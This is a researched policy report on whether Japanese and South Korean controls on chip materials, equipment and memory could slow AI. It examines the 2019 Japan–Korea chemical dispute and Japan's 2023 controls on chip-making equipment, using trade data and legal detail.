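# Chip supply-chain controls in Japan and South Korea as a means of slowing AI

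## What Japan and South Korea supply to AI, and what slowing AI can mean

Chip supply-chain controls are government rules on who may buy, sell or make advanced chips and the machines, materials and components used to make them. The United States has used such rules since October 2022 to hold back China's artificial intelligence (AI) and has pressed its allies to adopt matching ones. Japan and South Korea are among the allies whose cooperation matters most. Japanese firms supply much of the equipment in advanced chip factories and nearly all of one critical chemical. Two South Korean firms make most of the memory that feeds data to AI processors.

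Some people who favour controls on these goods want China's AI to fall behind. Others want AI to advance more slowly everywhere, because they think it is becoming dangerous faster than anyone can make it safe. A restriction on the same machine or chemical could serve either aim, but the rules would differ, and so would the odds of Japan or South Korea adopting them.

### Why chips matter to AI

Training an AI model means adjusting the billions or even trillions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and developers count the total in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the class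 of Nvidia's H100, would need about 250 years to do the training if it achieved half its peak speed in practice. A thousand such chips would need about three months.

The number of chips a developer can get limits how large a model it can train in a reasonable time. Scher and colleagues also credit better algorithms for AI progress, noting that they make models trained with a fixed amount of computation more capable. A developer short of chips can therefore still make progress, but more slowly than it otherwise would.

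### From wafer to accelerator

An AI accelerator is a package that holds one or more processor chips and several stacks of memory. Each chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon up to 300 millimetres across. Five firms meet roughly 75% of world demand for wafers, according to Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026): Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, SK Siltron of South Korea, and Siltronic of Germany. The industry association SEMI reports that AI has raised demand for epitaxial wafers, which have an extra layer of grown crystal and are used for processors, and for polished wafers, which are used for memory.

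The factory then builds the circuit layer by layer. It cleans the wafer, deposits thin films on it, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto the coating, and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. TrendForce's *Japanese Equipment Giant TEL Emerges as Major Winner as EUV Orders Surge* (2024), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Japan's Tokyo Electron was the only firm in the world with equipment for four consecutive steps: deposition, coating and developing, etching, and cleaning. Its market position varies widely by step. Asia Business Daily's *Japan's Contribution to 'Chip 4' Inclusion* put its 2022 market share at 38% in deposition and 20% in cleaning. The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong rivals in deposition. MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Processing Equipment Market Growth 2025-2031* lists three South Korean firms,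 Wonik IPS, Eugene Technology and TES, among the smaller suppliers.

Japan's control is strongest over photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and the machines that apply and develop it. The finest layers of an advanced chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which requires its own photoresist. Three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, held about 90% of the EUV photoresist market in 2025, according to a market-research estimate that the Korean outlet Digital Today reported. A machine called a coater drips the resist onto the wafer and spins the wafer to spread an even film. After exposure, a developer washes away the unwanted resist. Tokyo Electron had 91% of the world market for these coaters and developers in 2025, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), an analyst note that Tokyo Electron commissioned.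 That figure is roughly in line with the 2022 figure of 87% in Asia Business Daily.

ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the EUV machines that project the pattern, as TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* confirms. But the machines need masks that carry the pattern, and Japan's Hoya leads the market for the blank plates used to make them. Digital Today also reports that 2-nanometre chips have over 30% more EUV layers than 3-nanometre chips. Each extra layer needs another coat of resist and another pass through a coater.

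In 2025, Tokyo Electron had only 23% of the market for dry etching, which removes material with reactive gas, but it has monopolies in some narrower segments. According to Envalith, it has the entire market for a kind of etching that removes material evenly in all directions, which the newest transistors require. A government that wanted to know what it could withhold would have to look at individual process steps, because the categories in market reports are too broad.

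South Korea's main contribution is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers stack chips of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, and mount the stacks beside the processor. A base die at the bottom of each stack connects the memory to the processor. Samsung makes the base die for its HBM4, the current generation, in its own 4-nanometre process (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, iNews24). Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators use HBM4.

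In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The two Korean firms' combined share was 83%, up from 79% in each of the previous four quarters. Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Which of the two leads hardly matters for export policy, since both answer to the same government.

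Once the chips are finished, the factory cuts the wafers apart, joins processor and memory in one package, and tests the result. TrendForce's *Analysis of the Development and Future Strategies of Japan’s Semiconductor Equipment* (2024) counts cutting and testing among Japan's comparative strengths. Disco makes cutting and grinding machines, and Advantest makes testers. TrendForce (2026) reports that Advantest's sales grew by roughly 20% in the last fiscal year and Disco's by nearly 10%. Tokyo Electron sells bonding machines for packaging. It also sells probers, which bring a bare chip into contact with test equipment so that the factory can discard faulty chips early, because one bad chip can ruin a package of good ones.

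### Chokepoints and replaceable inputs

An input is a chokepoint if few firms make it and a buyer who loses access cannot find or build a substitute for years. EUV photoresist and coaters are chokepoints. Most etching equipment is not, because a factory that Tokyo Electron turned away could buy from Lam Research. Japan could therefore achieve little by withholding ordinary etchers on its own, but it could greatly weaken an American ban by continuing to sell them. This is why US officials have cared so much about Japanese sales even in markets that Japan does not dominate.

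How long a chokepoint lasts depends on how hard the blocked buyer tries to get around it and how advanced the product is. Japan restricted sales of some chip chemicals to South Korea in 2019. Digital Today reports that Korean firms have since replaced more of the general-purpose materials, but their dependence on Japan rises again with each new generation of chips. Samsung has been evaluating Korean-made EUV mask blanks, and Dongjin Semichem is developing a Korean EUV photoresist. But for High-NA, the most advanced EUV process, Korean factories still struggle to get enough working chips without Japanese materials.

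Coaters have also faced competition from a "dry resist" system made by Lam Research, which ETNews described in 2020. It deposits the photoresist as a vapour instead of spinning it on as a liquid. Tokyo Electron's share of the coater market was higher five years later, but that figure may not count dry-resist machines.

China has the strongest reason of any buyer to find substitutes, and it has made some progress. TrendForce reports that Chinese toolmakers are taking share from Japanese, European and American firms, and that chipmakers in China must now buy more than half of their equipment domestically when they expand production. In memory, the Chinese firm CXMT had 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures cited in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Most of that is ordinary DRAM, and Counterpoint's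 HBM ranking for the second quarter includes no Chinese firm.

South Korea's own chokepoint, memory, also depends on foreign equipment. Factories there bought $25.75 billion of chip-making equipment in 2025, almost a fifth of world sales, according to *2025年の世界半導体製造装置販売額は前年比15％増の1,351億ドル* (2026), a release from the Japanese industry association SEAJ. SemiMedia reported in 2025 that Japan has about 30% of the world equipment market by revenue, second to the United States. Japanese or American restrictions on equipment could therefore affect Korean memory production whatever the Korean government decided.

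### The legal tools

An export licence is a government's permission to send a listed item or technology abroad. Governments decide who needs one in four main ways, which CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* compares across the United States and its allies as of early 2025. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

List-based controls restrict exports of specified goods. Japan added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its list in 2023. End-user controls restrict sales to specified buyers, and the best known is the US Entity List, which includes the Chinese company Huawei. Catch-all controls, also called end-use controls, cover unlisted goods when the buyer or the intended use is of concern. Services controls apply to what people do abroad. Under US rules, an engineer may need a licence to help run an advanced chip factory in China even if none of its machines are under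 export restrictions.

Japan and South Korea have weaker versions of most of these controls. CSIS found that both countries' catch-all and services controls covered only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. The United States had extended its controls much further in October 2022, arguing that help with advanced chips in China could amount to support for such weapons. Neither ally had publicly put a Chinese AI or chip company under end-user controls. A Japanese firm could therefore keep selling unlisted parts to an advanced factory in China and send staff to install them, which an American competitor could not do.

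The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials decide on applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. The United States generally applies this policy to sales of controlled AI chips to China, so the licence requirement works as a ban. Other governments may require a licence for the same item but approve most applications.

The United States also has a tool that no ally can match, the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). Under this rule, it claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign firms make abroad if those goods contain US technology or come from factories that use it. The December 2024 version extends to foreign chip-making equipment that contains any US-origin chip. A chip counts as US-origin if American machines were used to make it, which CSIS reads as covering practically every chip in the world. The rule also lets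 the United States restrict HBM that Korean firms ship from Korea.

Before 2022 the allies mostly coordinated export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on common lists of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. It works badly for AI chips because every member, including Russia, must consent to a new item, and members usually consider additions only once a year. CSIS estimates that a new listing can take up to three years even when no member is obstructive. The founding document also provides that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members can still add items to their own national lists, as Japan did in 2023 under its 1949 foreign-trade law.

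### Two meanings of slowing AI

All of these tools govern where goods and expertise may go. A production control would instead limit what a factory may make or how much, for example by capping monthly HBM output or banning processors above a certain speed.

The current memory shortage shows why the difference matters. *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung has already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, that customers are asking for more, and that Samsung expects supply to stay tight in 2028. If South Korea refused every licence to send HBM to China, Samsung would sell the same stacks to someone else, probably an American data-centre company. Chinese developers would have less computing power, but the world would have about as much as before. The lost sales might reduce output in a slack market, but in late 2026 supply is tight.

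A refusal of this sort is a rival-directed control, a rule meant to hold back a particular country's AI or chip industry. US policy since 2022 has had this aim. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) describes the goal as denying China the computing power for next-generation AI and advanced military capabilities. Park argues that Washington can achieve little without the allies that make memory and chip-making equipment. In 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said of China's position in AI and chips, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Someone with that goal has no reason to want American, Japanese or Korean AI to slow down, and may well want it to speed up.

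A general slowdown rule is meant to slow the growth of AI capability everywhere, including at home and among allies. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a full example of such a rule. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the compute they estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory onwards, and large chip clusters could operate only in monitored facilities. The plan also includes export controls on AI chips and the inputs used to make them.

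A Japanese licence requirement for coaters could be meant to hold back a rival or to slow AI generally, and the list of goods would not show which. The treatment of allies would, because a control aimed at a rival lets allies buy and leaves domestic factories alone, while a general slowdown has to restrict both. A general rule would fit better with Wassenaar's ban on targeting a state, though adopting it there would still require Russia's consent.

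Neither Japan nor South Korea appears to have adopted a general rule to slow AI. The powers that CSIS compared in early 2025 cover exports and technology transfer, and none caps domestic production. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for an agreement like theirs did not yet exist. Neither source covers 2026, but Samsung budgeted 76.8 trillion won of investment for its chip division that year and was considering more factories, which would make little sense if South Korea limited production.

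## Japan's 2019 restrictions on chip chemicals sold to South Korea

The best evidence of what happens when Japan restricts chip materials comes from a dispute with South Korea unrelated to AI. In July 2019 the Japanese government made it harder to ship three chemicals to Korean factories: photoresist; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant material for displays and chips. The trade was small compared with the chip industry it supplied. South Korea bought about $510 million of these chemicals from Japan in 2018, even counting grades that the new rule did not cover, according to import figures in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023). Chips made up about a fifth of all South Korean exports.

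### A licence for every contract

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan objected that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. On 1 July 2019 its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced a new licensing rule for chip chemicals sold to South Korea, which took effect on 4 July. Exporters had previously been able to use a bulk licence, which covered repeated shipments, normally for three years. They now needed an individual licence for each contract and had to give details of the buyer and the product. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the rule also covered related technology, and applications had to go to METI's security licensing division instead of a local office. METI could make the change this quickly because it only had to amend its own guidelines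 and did not need a new law.

On 2 August the cabinet went further and removed South Korea from the "white list" of 27 trusted destinations, effective 28 August, as the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC explained in *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019). This made exports of unlisted goods to South Korea subject to catch-all controls.

METI said it imposed the restrictions because it could no longer trust South Korea's handling of sensitive goods. Asia Economy's *Industry Minister Urges Measures to Restore Japan Export Restrictions to Previous Levels* lists three complaints: the two governments had held no policy dialogue for three years, South Korea had no legal basis for catch-all controls on conventional weapons, and its export-control offices were weak. South Korea saw the measures as retaliation for the court ruling. The timing supports that reading, as does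 the fact that Japan kept most of the restrictions until relations improved in 2023, even though South Korea was addressing all three complaints by mid-2020.

South Korea responded in August 2019 by moving to take Japan off its own trusted list and announcing it would end a military intelligence pact that the United States valued. In September it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which set up a panel in July 2020. South Korea argued there that the rule caused needless delay, uncertainty and cost, according to Kim Hyung-min's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*. Japan replied that it was following normal international practice for goods with military uses.

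In March 2023 the two countries' leaders met, METI restored bulk licences for the three chemicals, and South Korea withdrew its complaint to the WTO before it ruled. South Korea put Japan back on its trusted list on 24 April, which cut the review time for exports to Japan from 15 days to five, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Reinstate Japan's White List from the 24th*. Japan restored South Korea to its own list on 21 July, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023).

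### What happened to trade in each chemical

In *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (2024), the economist Younghoon Kim used monthly Korean customs data to track imports of the three chemicals. In the table, 100 is the average monthly value of imports from Japan between January 2018 and June 2019.

| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports before the rule | Imports from Japan, July 2019 | Average, July–December 2019 | Average, July 2019–December 2020 | Japan's share after the rule |
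|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 94% | 192 | 99 | 110 | 94% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | 109 | 85 | 83 | 40% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 43% | 17 | 8 | 12 | 11% |

Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell almost immediately. In a revised version of their paper, Makioka and Zhang (2024) compared them with exports of similar products and exports to other countries. They estimate that the restrictions cut the value of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 97% in the third quarter of 2019. In 2021, these exports were still well below their level before the restrictions.

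Kim writes that Japan never barred a shipment. But METI issued its first individual licence only on 8 August, five weeks after the rule began, and a delay that long also restricts a factory that needs regular deliveries. Hydrogen fluoride exports were probably affected most because officials class the chemical as related to chemical weapons and examine applications more strictly.

South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan nearly doubled in July 2019 despite the restrictions. The rule covered mainly EUV resist, which makes up less than 1% of its customs category by weight, and exporters had no licences for those grades between 4 July and 8 August. Most of the extra purchases were therefore presumably ordinary resist, bought in case Japan extended the rule, or goods that had left Japan before it began. Imports dropped by two-thirds two months after the announcement. METI allowed bulk licences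 again for some photoresist sales in December 2019, and imports recovered in 2020.

The polyimide figures are weak evidence of the rule's effect because both customs codes used to track the trade include a lot of material that the rule did not cover. Kim found a modest shift from Japan towards China, while Makioka and Zhang, using a different code, found no noticeable change.

To explain why firms hoarded one chemical and switched suppliers for another, Kim built a model of a factory that buys an input from Japan and from one other country. The risk that Japan will refuse the next shipment makes the factory build up stocks. The extra cost of importing under the new rule pushes it towards the other supplier. Nobody can observe how large Korean firms thought the risk was, so Kim tied it to the number of news articles about the dispute in each two-week period, *n*:

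perceived risk = Φ(−1.804 + 0.226 ln(*n* + 1))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The formula gives a risk of about 45% in early August 2019, when there were 1,617 articles, and under 4% in late 2020. Kim chose the two constants to fit the trade data, so these risk estimates do not independently measure what firms believed.

The model reproduces both the hoarding and the switching, even when Kim assumes that all three chemicals are equally easy to replace and equally costly to license. The main difference between them is Japan's share of supply before the dispute. A factory that gets 94% of an input from Japan stocks up because it has few other suppliers, while one that gets 43% can switch to suppliers it already uses. This isn't a clean test, because most photoresist never needed an individual licence, but the logic seems sound.

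### Detours, and whether chip output fell

Korean buyers got around the restriction on EUV photoresist within weeks. Samsung bought six to ten months' supply from a Belgian producer partly owned by Japan's JSR. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of Korean photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which is consistent with Samsung buying EUV grades. Kim found that Japanese photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, so some of the increase was probably Japanese resist shipped through Belgium.

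Shipments through third countries mattered less for hydrogen fluoride. In the 2023 version of their paper, Makioka and Zhang estimate that Korean imports rose by 282% from the United States and 144% from Taiwan, and they suggest that Japanese firms may have shipped some hydrogen fluoride through the United States. But South Korea had bought only about $600,000 worth from the United States in 2018, compared with $73 million from Japan. If imports from the United States and Taiwan rose by those percentages from their 2018 levels, the increases would replace roughly a quarter of the lost Japanese supply. Kim found that imports from China also fell, by about 35%. Korean producers, existing stocks and lower use would therefore have to account for most of the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, since Makioka and Zhang found little change in total hydrogen fluoride imports relative to other products.

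There is no good evidence that the restrictions reduced chip output. Neither study measured output directly. Makioka and Zhang found a dip in the quantity of Korean chip exports in the last quarter of 2019, but the world memory market was slumping at the time, and they call the link to the restrictions inconclusive.

They also found two side effects on trade in chip-making equipment. Korean imports from the Netherlands, where ASML is based, temporarily fell to almost nothing in the third quarter of 2019, perhaps because firms did not want new EUV machines before they had secured the resist to run them. Meanwhile, Korean equipment exports to China rose several-fold, which the two economists saw as a possible sign that Samsung and SK Hynix were moving production to their Chinese factories. Such a shift would work against efforts to hold China back, but those exports had been rising since 2018,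 and China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry.

### New plants in South Korea

Taipei Times (2019) reported that suppliers and experts were already warning in August 2019 that the curbs could weaken Japan's hold on the market. That month the South Korean government named 100 strategic products, including the three chemicals, and promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to make more of them at home. In January 2020 it announced that a Korean firm, Soulbrain, could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chips. Samsung later began using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production.

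The programme seems to have expanded existing skills more than it created new ones. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that listed Korean companies able to make the restricted materials added production capacity and sold more, but did not increase their research spending. The subsidies were associated with higher profits, but the paper found no evidence that they led to more research.

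Korean firms could replace much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride within months, but Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* still put dependence on Japanese photoresist at 70% in March 2023.

Japanese suppliers also responded by producing more in South Korea. Makioka and Zhang collected financial accounts for four of them: Morita Chemical, Kanto Denka, Central Glass and Zeon. Average sales of their Korean subsidiaries were 56% higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, and the subsidiaries' capital investment roughly doubled in 2019. The parent companies' sales in Japan fell by 2.6% in 2019, 2.3% in 2020 and 10.3% in 2021.

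This evidence is too weak to show that Japan drove its own industry abroad, because four companies are a small sample and the pandemic began in the middle of the period. In slides on the same research (2023), Makioka and Zhang acknowledge that the subsidiaries' sales were already growing before July 2019. Some of the 2019 investment must also have been planned before the dispute, and Japan's total output of hydrofluoric acid showed no obvious decline. The safest reading is that the restrictions gave Japanese firms another reason to build near customers they were afraid of losing.

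### How far the case carries over to AI

Controls on materials can reduce output from existing factories sooner than controls on equipment, because factories use up chemicals every day, while installed machines keep working after their maker stops selling new ones. How soon output falls depends on how much the buyer has in stock. Samsung's Belgian purchase alone would have lasted more than half a year, so a government that announced a restriction well in advance, or tightened it gradually, would give buyers time to protect themselves.

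Japan was also dealing with a friendly country, and it granted licences. The case shows the effects of delay and uncertainty, which were probably smaller than the effects of outright refusal would have been. If Japan had refused every application and stopped the Belgian sales too, Korean EUV production might have been in serious trouble within a year, because no Korean firm could have supplied the resist. But a lasting ban would have given South Korea a much stronger reason to develop its own resist.

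Restricting hydrogen fluoride, the chemical most affected by the 2019 rule, would give Japan little hold over China, at least in ordinary grades, because China itself supplied 63% of South Korea's imports in 2018. Restricting EUV photoresist would also have little effect while Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's EUV machines. Older kinds of photoresist would matter most, but the 2019 rule did not cover them, so the dispute offers no direct evidence about the effect of restricting them. Japan might get more help in closing indirect supply routes than it did in 2019, since the United States also wants to hold back China's AI and had no such interest in blocking Samsung. Japan could also refuse to let its firms take the relevant technology to Chinese subsidiaries. But China can retaliate by restricting its own chip materials.

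If Japan banned all sales of EUV resist to South Korea, it would slow AI in general more than it would hold back China, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM. The 2019 dispute suggests that METI could impose such a ban within days, but gives no reason to think that Japan would want to. Even during that bitter dispute, METI did not restrict ordinary photoresist, and it began to relax the rule on the rest within six months.

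## Japan's 2023 controls on chip-making equipment

METI used its licensing powers again in 2023, this time at the request of the United States, and Chinese chipmakers had the most to lose. Since 23 July 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send 23 more types of chip-making equipment from Japan to any country.

### The American request

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Japanese and Dutch firms could still sell China much of the equipment that their American competitors could not. A US official told Reuters, as quoted by CSIS, that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

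In January 2023 the American, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding that they never published. Press reports gave the outline, and in February Kevin Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of commerce, told a Senate committee what it left out. METI published a draft rule on 31 March and took comments until 29 April, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023). It issued the final rule on 23 May, to take effect two months later, and Chinese chipmakers used the long notice to stockpile equipment.

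The 2023 controls were unusual for Japan. Hamamoto (2026) writes in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* that the country had almost never before added goods to its control list because of an agreement among three governments, without waiting for consensus in an international body such as Wassenaar.

### From the statute to the machine

Japan's export controls are based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 requires a licence from the economy minister to export certain goods, and Article 25 requires one to transfer certain technology. The cabinet lists the goods by broad category in a table in a separate order, the Export Trade Control Order. Row 7, on electronics, includes equipment for making or testing chips.

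The technical specifications are in the *Ministerial Order Specifying Goods and Technologies* (1991), which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry issued and its successor, METI, often amends. METI also issues circulars that define the order's terms. An exporter has to check all of these to find out whether a machine needs a licence.

Row 7 already included chip-making equipment, so in 2023 METI only had to amend the ordinance and didn't need a vote in parliament or a new cabinet order. Nakagawa and colleagues count 10 categories of equipment before the change and 33 after it. METI could add more machines the same way within a few months.

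### The 23 items

Baker McKenzie sorts the new items by manufacturing step. The examples in the table come from the lists given by Nakagawa and colleagues and by Hamamoto.

| Step | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that strip polymer residue and copper oxide from a wafer in a vacuum |
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down ruthenium, or the reflective coating on EUV masks |
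| Annealing | 1 | Machines that heat thin films to remove voids |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners; coaters and developers for EUV photoresist; EUV pellicles, which keep dust off masks; machines that make pellicles |
| Etching | 3 | Machines that cut holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks and mask blanks |

The rule also covers software for running these machines and the technology needed to design or make them. DigiTimes, citing Japanese press reports, said the rule affected about ten suppliers, including Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric and Ulvac. It associated most of the items with chips of the 10-to-14-nanometre generation and beyond, but the rule contains no such limit. The ordinance describes what a machine can do, regardless of which chips the buyer intends to make with it.

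The list makes little use of Japan's near-monopoly in coaters and developers, because the new item covers only those designed for EUV photoresist. Chinese factories cannot buy EUV scanners to go with them, so they lose little from this restriction today. The restriction would matter much more if a Chinese company built a working EUV scanner.

### Checking a scanner against the list

A scanner projects the pattern for a circuit layer onto the wafer. Chinese factories depend on immersion scanners for their most advanced chips. These machines have water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer lines than a "dry" scanner that uses the same wavelength of light.

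The 2023 item applies to scanners with a light source of 193 nanometres or longer that meet this condition:

wavelength in nanometres × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The result is a rough estimate, in nanometres, of the finest detail the scanner can print in one exposure. The item leaves out scanners that an older item already covers. CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置（貨物等省令第６条第十七号ヘ、ヲ、エ、テ）* (2026) gives the text of both. The older one applies to any scanner with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, and to others if the same calculation with 0.35 in place of 0.25 gives 45 or less. Typical machines come out as follows:

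| Scanner | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Result with 0.25 | Result with 0.35 | Position in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | not needed | not needed | Already on the list |
| Immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 35.7 | 50.0 | Newly on the list |
| Dry | 193 | 0.93 | 51.9 | 72.6 | Not on the list |

A scanner using 193-nanometre light meets the new condition if its numerical aperture is at least 1.07. A lens working in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so the formula separates immersion scanners from dry ones even though it has no term for water.

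METI narrowed this item a year later. Since 8 September 2024 it has covered only scanners with an overlay accuracy of 2.4 nanometres or better, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), so less accurate immersion scanners came off the list. Overlay accuracy is how closely a machine can line up one pattern with another that it printed earlier. It matters most when a factory without EUV builds up a fine layer from several exposures. METI said it had reviewed its limits in light of other countries' controls, to keep competition between exporters fair.

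A buyer could get around the narrower item by ordering a less accurate scanner and improving it later. In May 2025 METI added upgrade equipment to the list. Under the April 2026 text reproduced by CISTEC, an upgrade needs a licence if it brings an immersion scanner within both limits, or if it raises the hourly output of a listed scanner by at least 1%.

### Licences by destination

Every destination is subject to the licence requirement, but the paperwork varies greatly. Nakagawa and colleagues describe three kinds of bulk licence that matter here:

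- A general bulk licence covers less sensitive goods going to trusted countries.
- A special general bulk licence can also cover some other countries, but the exporter must have a compliance programme.
- A specific bulk licence covers repeated sales to the same established customer.

Their table of the bulk licences available under the new rule comes to this:

| Destination group | Equipment, and technology for using it | Technology for designing or making it |
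|---|---|---|
| Trusted countries, including the United States | General or special general | Specific |
| A second group of countries | Special general | Specific |
| A third group, including China | Specific | Specific |
| A fourth group, including North Korea | None | None |

Exports to 42 countries and territories qualify for a simpler procedure, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. These destinations include the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. Japan had put South Korea back on its trusted list only two days before the rule took effect. Samsung and SK Hynix can therefore equip their South Korean factories fairly easily. Exports to their factories in China do not qualify, because the procedure depends on the machine's destination, not the factory's owner.

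Jiji Press's *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that exports to China would need METI's individual approval. However, the table shows that a regular Chinese customer could in principle qualify for a specific bulk licence. How often METI grants either kind of licence matters more than which kind applies.

### The official purpose and the likely target

METI gave its reasons for the controls in *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023). It wanted to prevent military use of the equipment and to supplement the Wassenaar lists, and it had taken account of other countries' latest controls on chip-making equipment. The summary does not mention China or AI. Clarke reported in *Japan adds to chipmaking equipment export restrictions* that Yasutoshi Nishimura, then economy minister, said Japan was "fulfilling our responsibility as a technological nation".

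Most outside accounts describe China as the target. Jiji's headline said the rule was aimed at exports to China. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) traces the change to talks with the United States and the Netherlands about further restricting exports to China. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, however, describes the reports about China as speculation and notes that the controls apply regardless of destination.

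The reports are more convincing than the neutral wording. Japan acted after an American request about China, and it made licences easy to get for the allies that buy the same machines. This fits a control aimed at a rival, not one meant to slow AI generally. However, Hamamoto puts about 160 destinations, including China, under the stricter licensing rules.

The neutral wording was probably useful because it avoided an open breach of Wassenaar's principle against targeting a state and lets METI tighten or relax its treatment of China without rewriting the rule. But METI has to connect a refusal to military use, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to hold back Chinese AI. A commercial AI company with no visible military customers is a harder case under that test than under the American policy of denying China computing power.

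### Where the rule is weaker than the American one

METI can approve a sale to China if it sees no military risk. It does not start from a presumption of denial, according to a July 2023 Reuters report that CSIS cites. Hamamoto, whose company sells export-compliance software, says that approval for advanced equipment bound for China is hard to get in practice, but gives no figures on approvals.

A bigger difference is that the United States has restricted unlisted goods for Chinese factories that make advanced chips since October 2022, while Japan's 2023 rule did not. According to CSIS, the original American definition of advanced chips covered logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers.

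Wolf described two gaps in the three-government understanding. It did not restrict Japanese citizens from helping advanced factories in China, and it included no controls aimed at the production of chip-making equipment there. Japanese firms could therefore sell unlisted parts to Chinese toolmakers. Such sales may do more lasting harm to the policy than the sale of a few finished machines, because they help China replace imports altogether.

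Japan's end-user list was also much narrower than the US Entity List. In early 2025 it contained only organisations connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The Entity List covers organisations whose activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy, which is broad enough to include the Chinese toolmaker Naura.

Finally, Japan has no foreign direct product rule (FDPR). CSIS warns that Japanese firms could therefore escape controls by producing abroad, although the growth of their Korean subsidiaries after 2019 is weak evidence of this. Moving production of the 23 items would be difficult, because a firm needs a licence to send the designs abroad, even to the United States. However, foreign competitors could keep producing, as could subsidiaries that already had the designs.

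Some of these gaps result from limits in Japanese law, and others from the government's choices. METI could immediately refuse more applications, and could add more machines to its list by ordinance. A Japanese FDPR would be a much larger legal step. CSIS concludes that missing powers only partly explain why allies have lagged behind, and that their willingness to act also matters. The United States has since pressed Japan to close the gaps.

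### New chips and machines on the list

METI has amended the list repeatedly since 2023. In September 2024 it added quantum computers, chips that work near absolute zero, and technology for making gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest processors. It also revised seven of the original equipment entries, including the one for immersion scanners.

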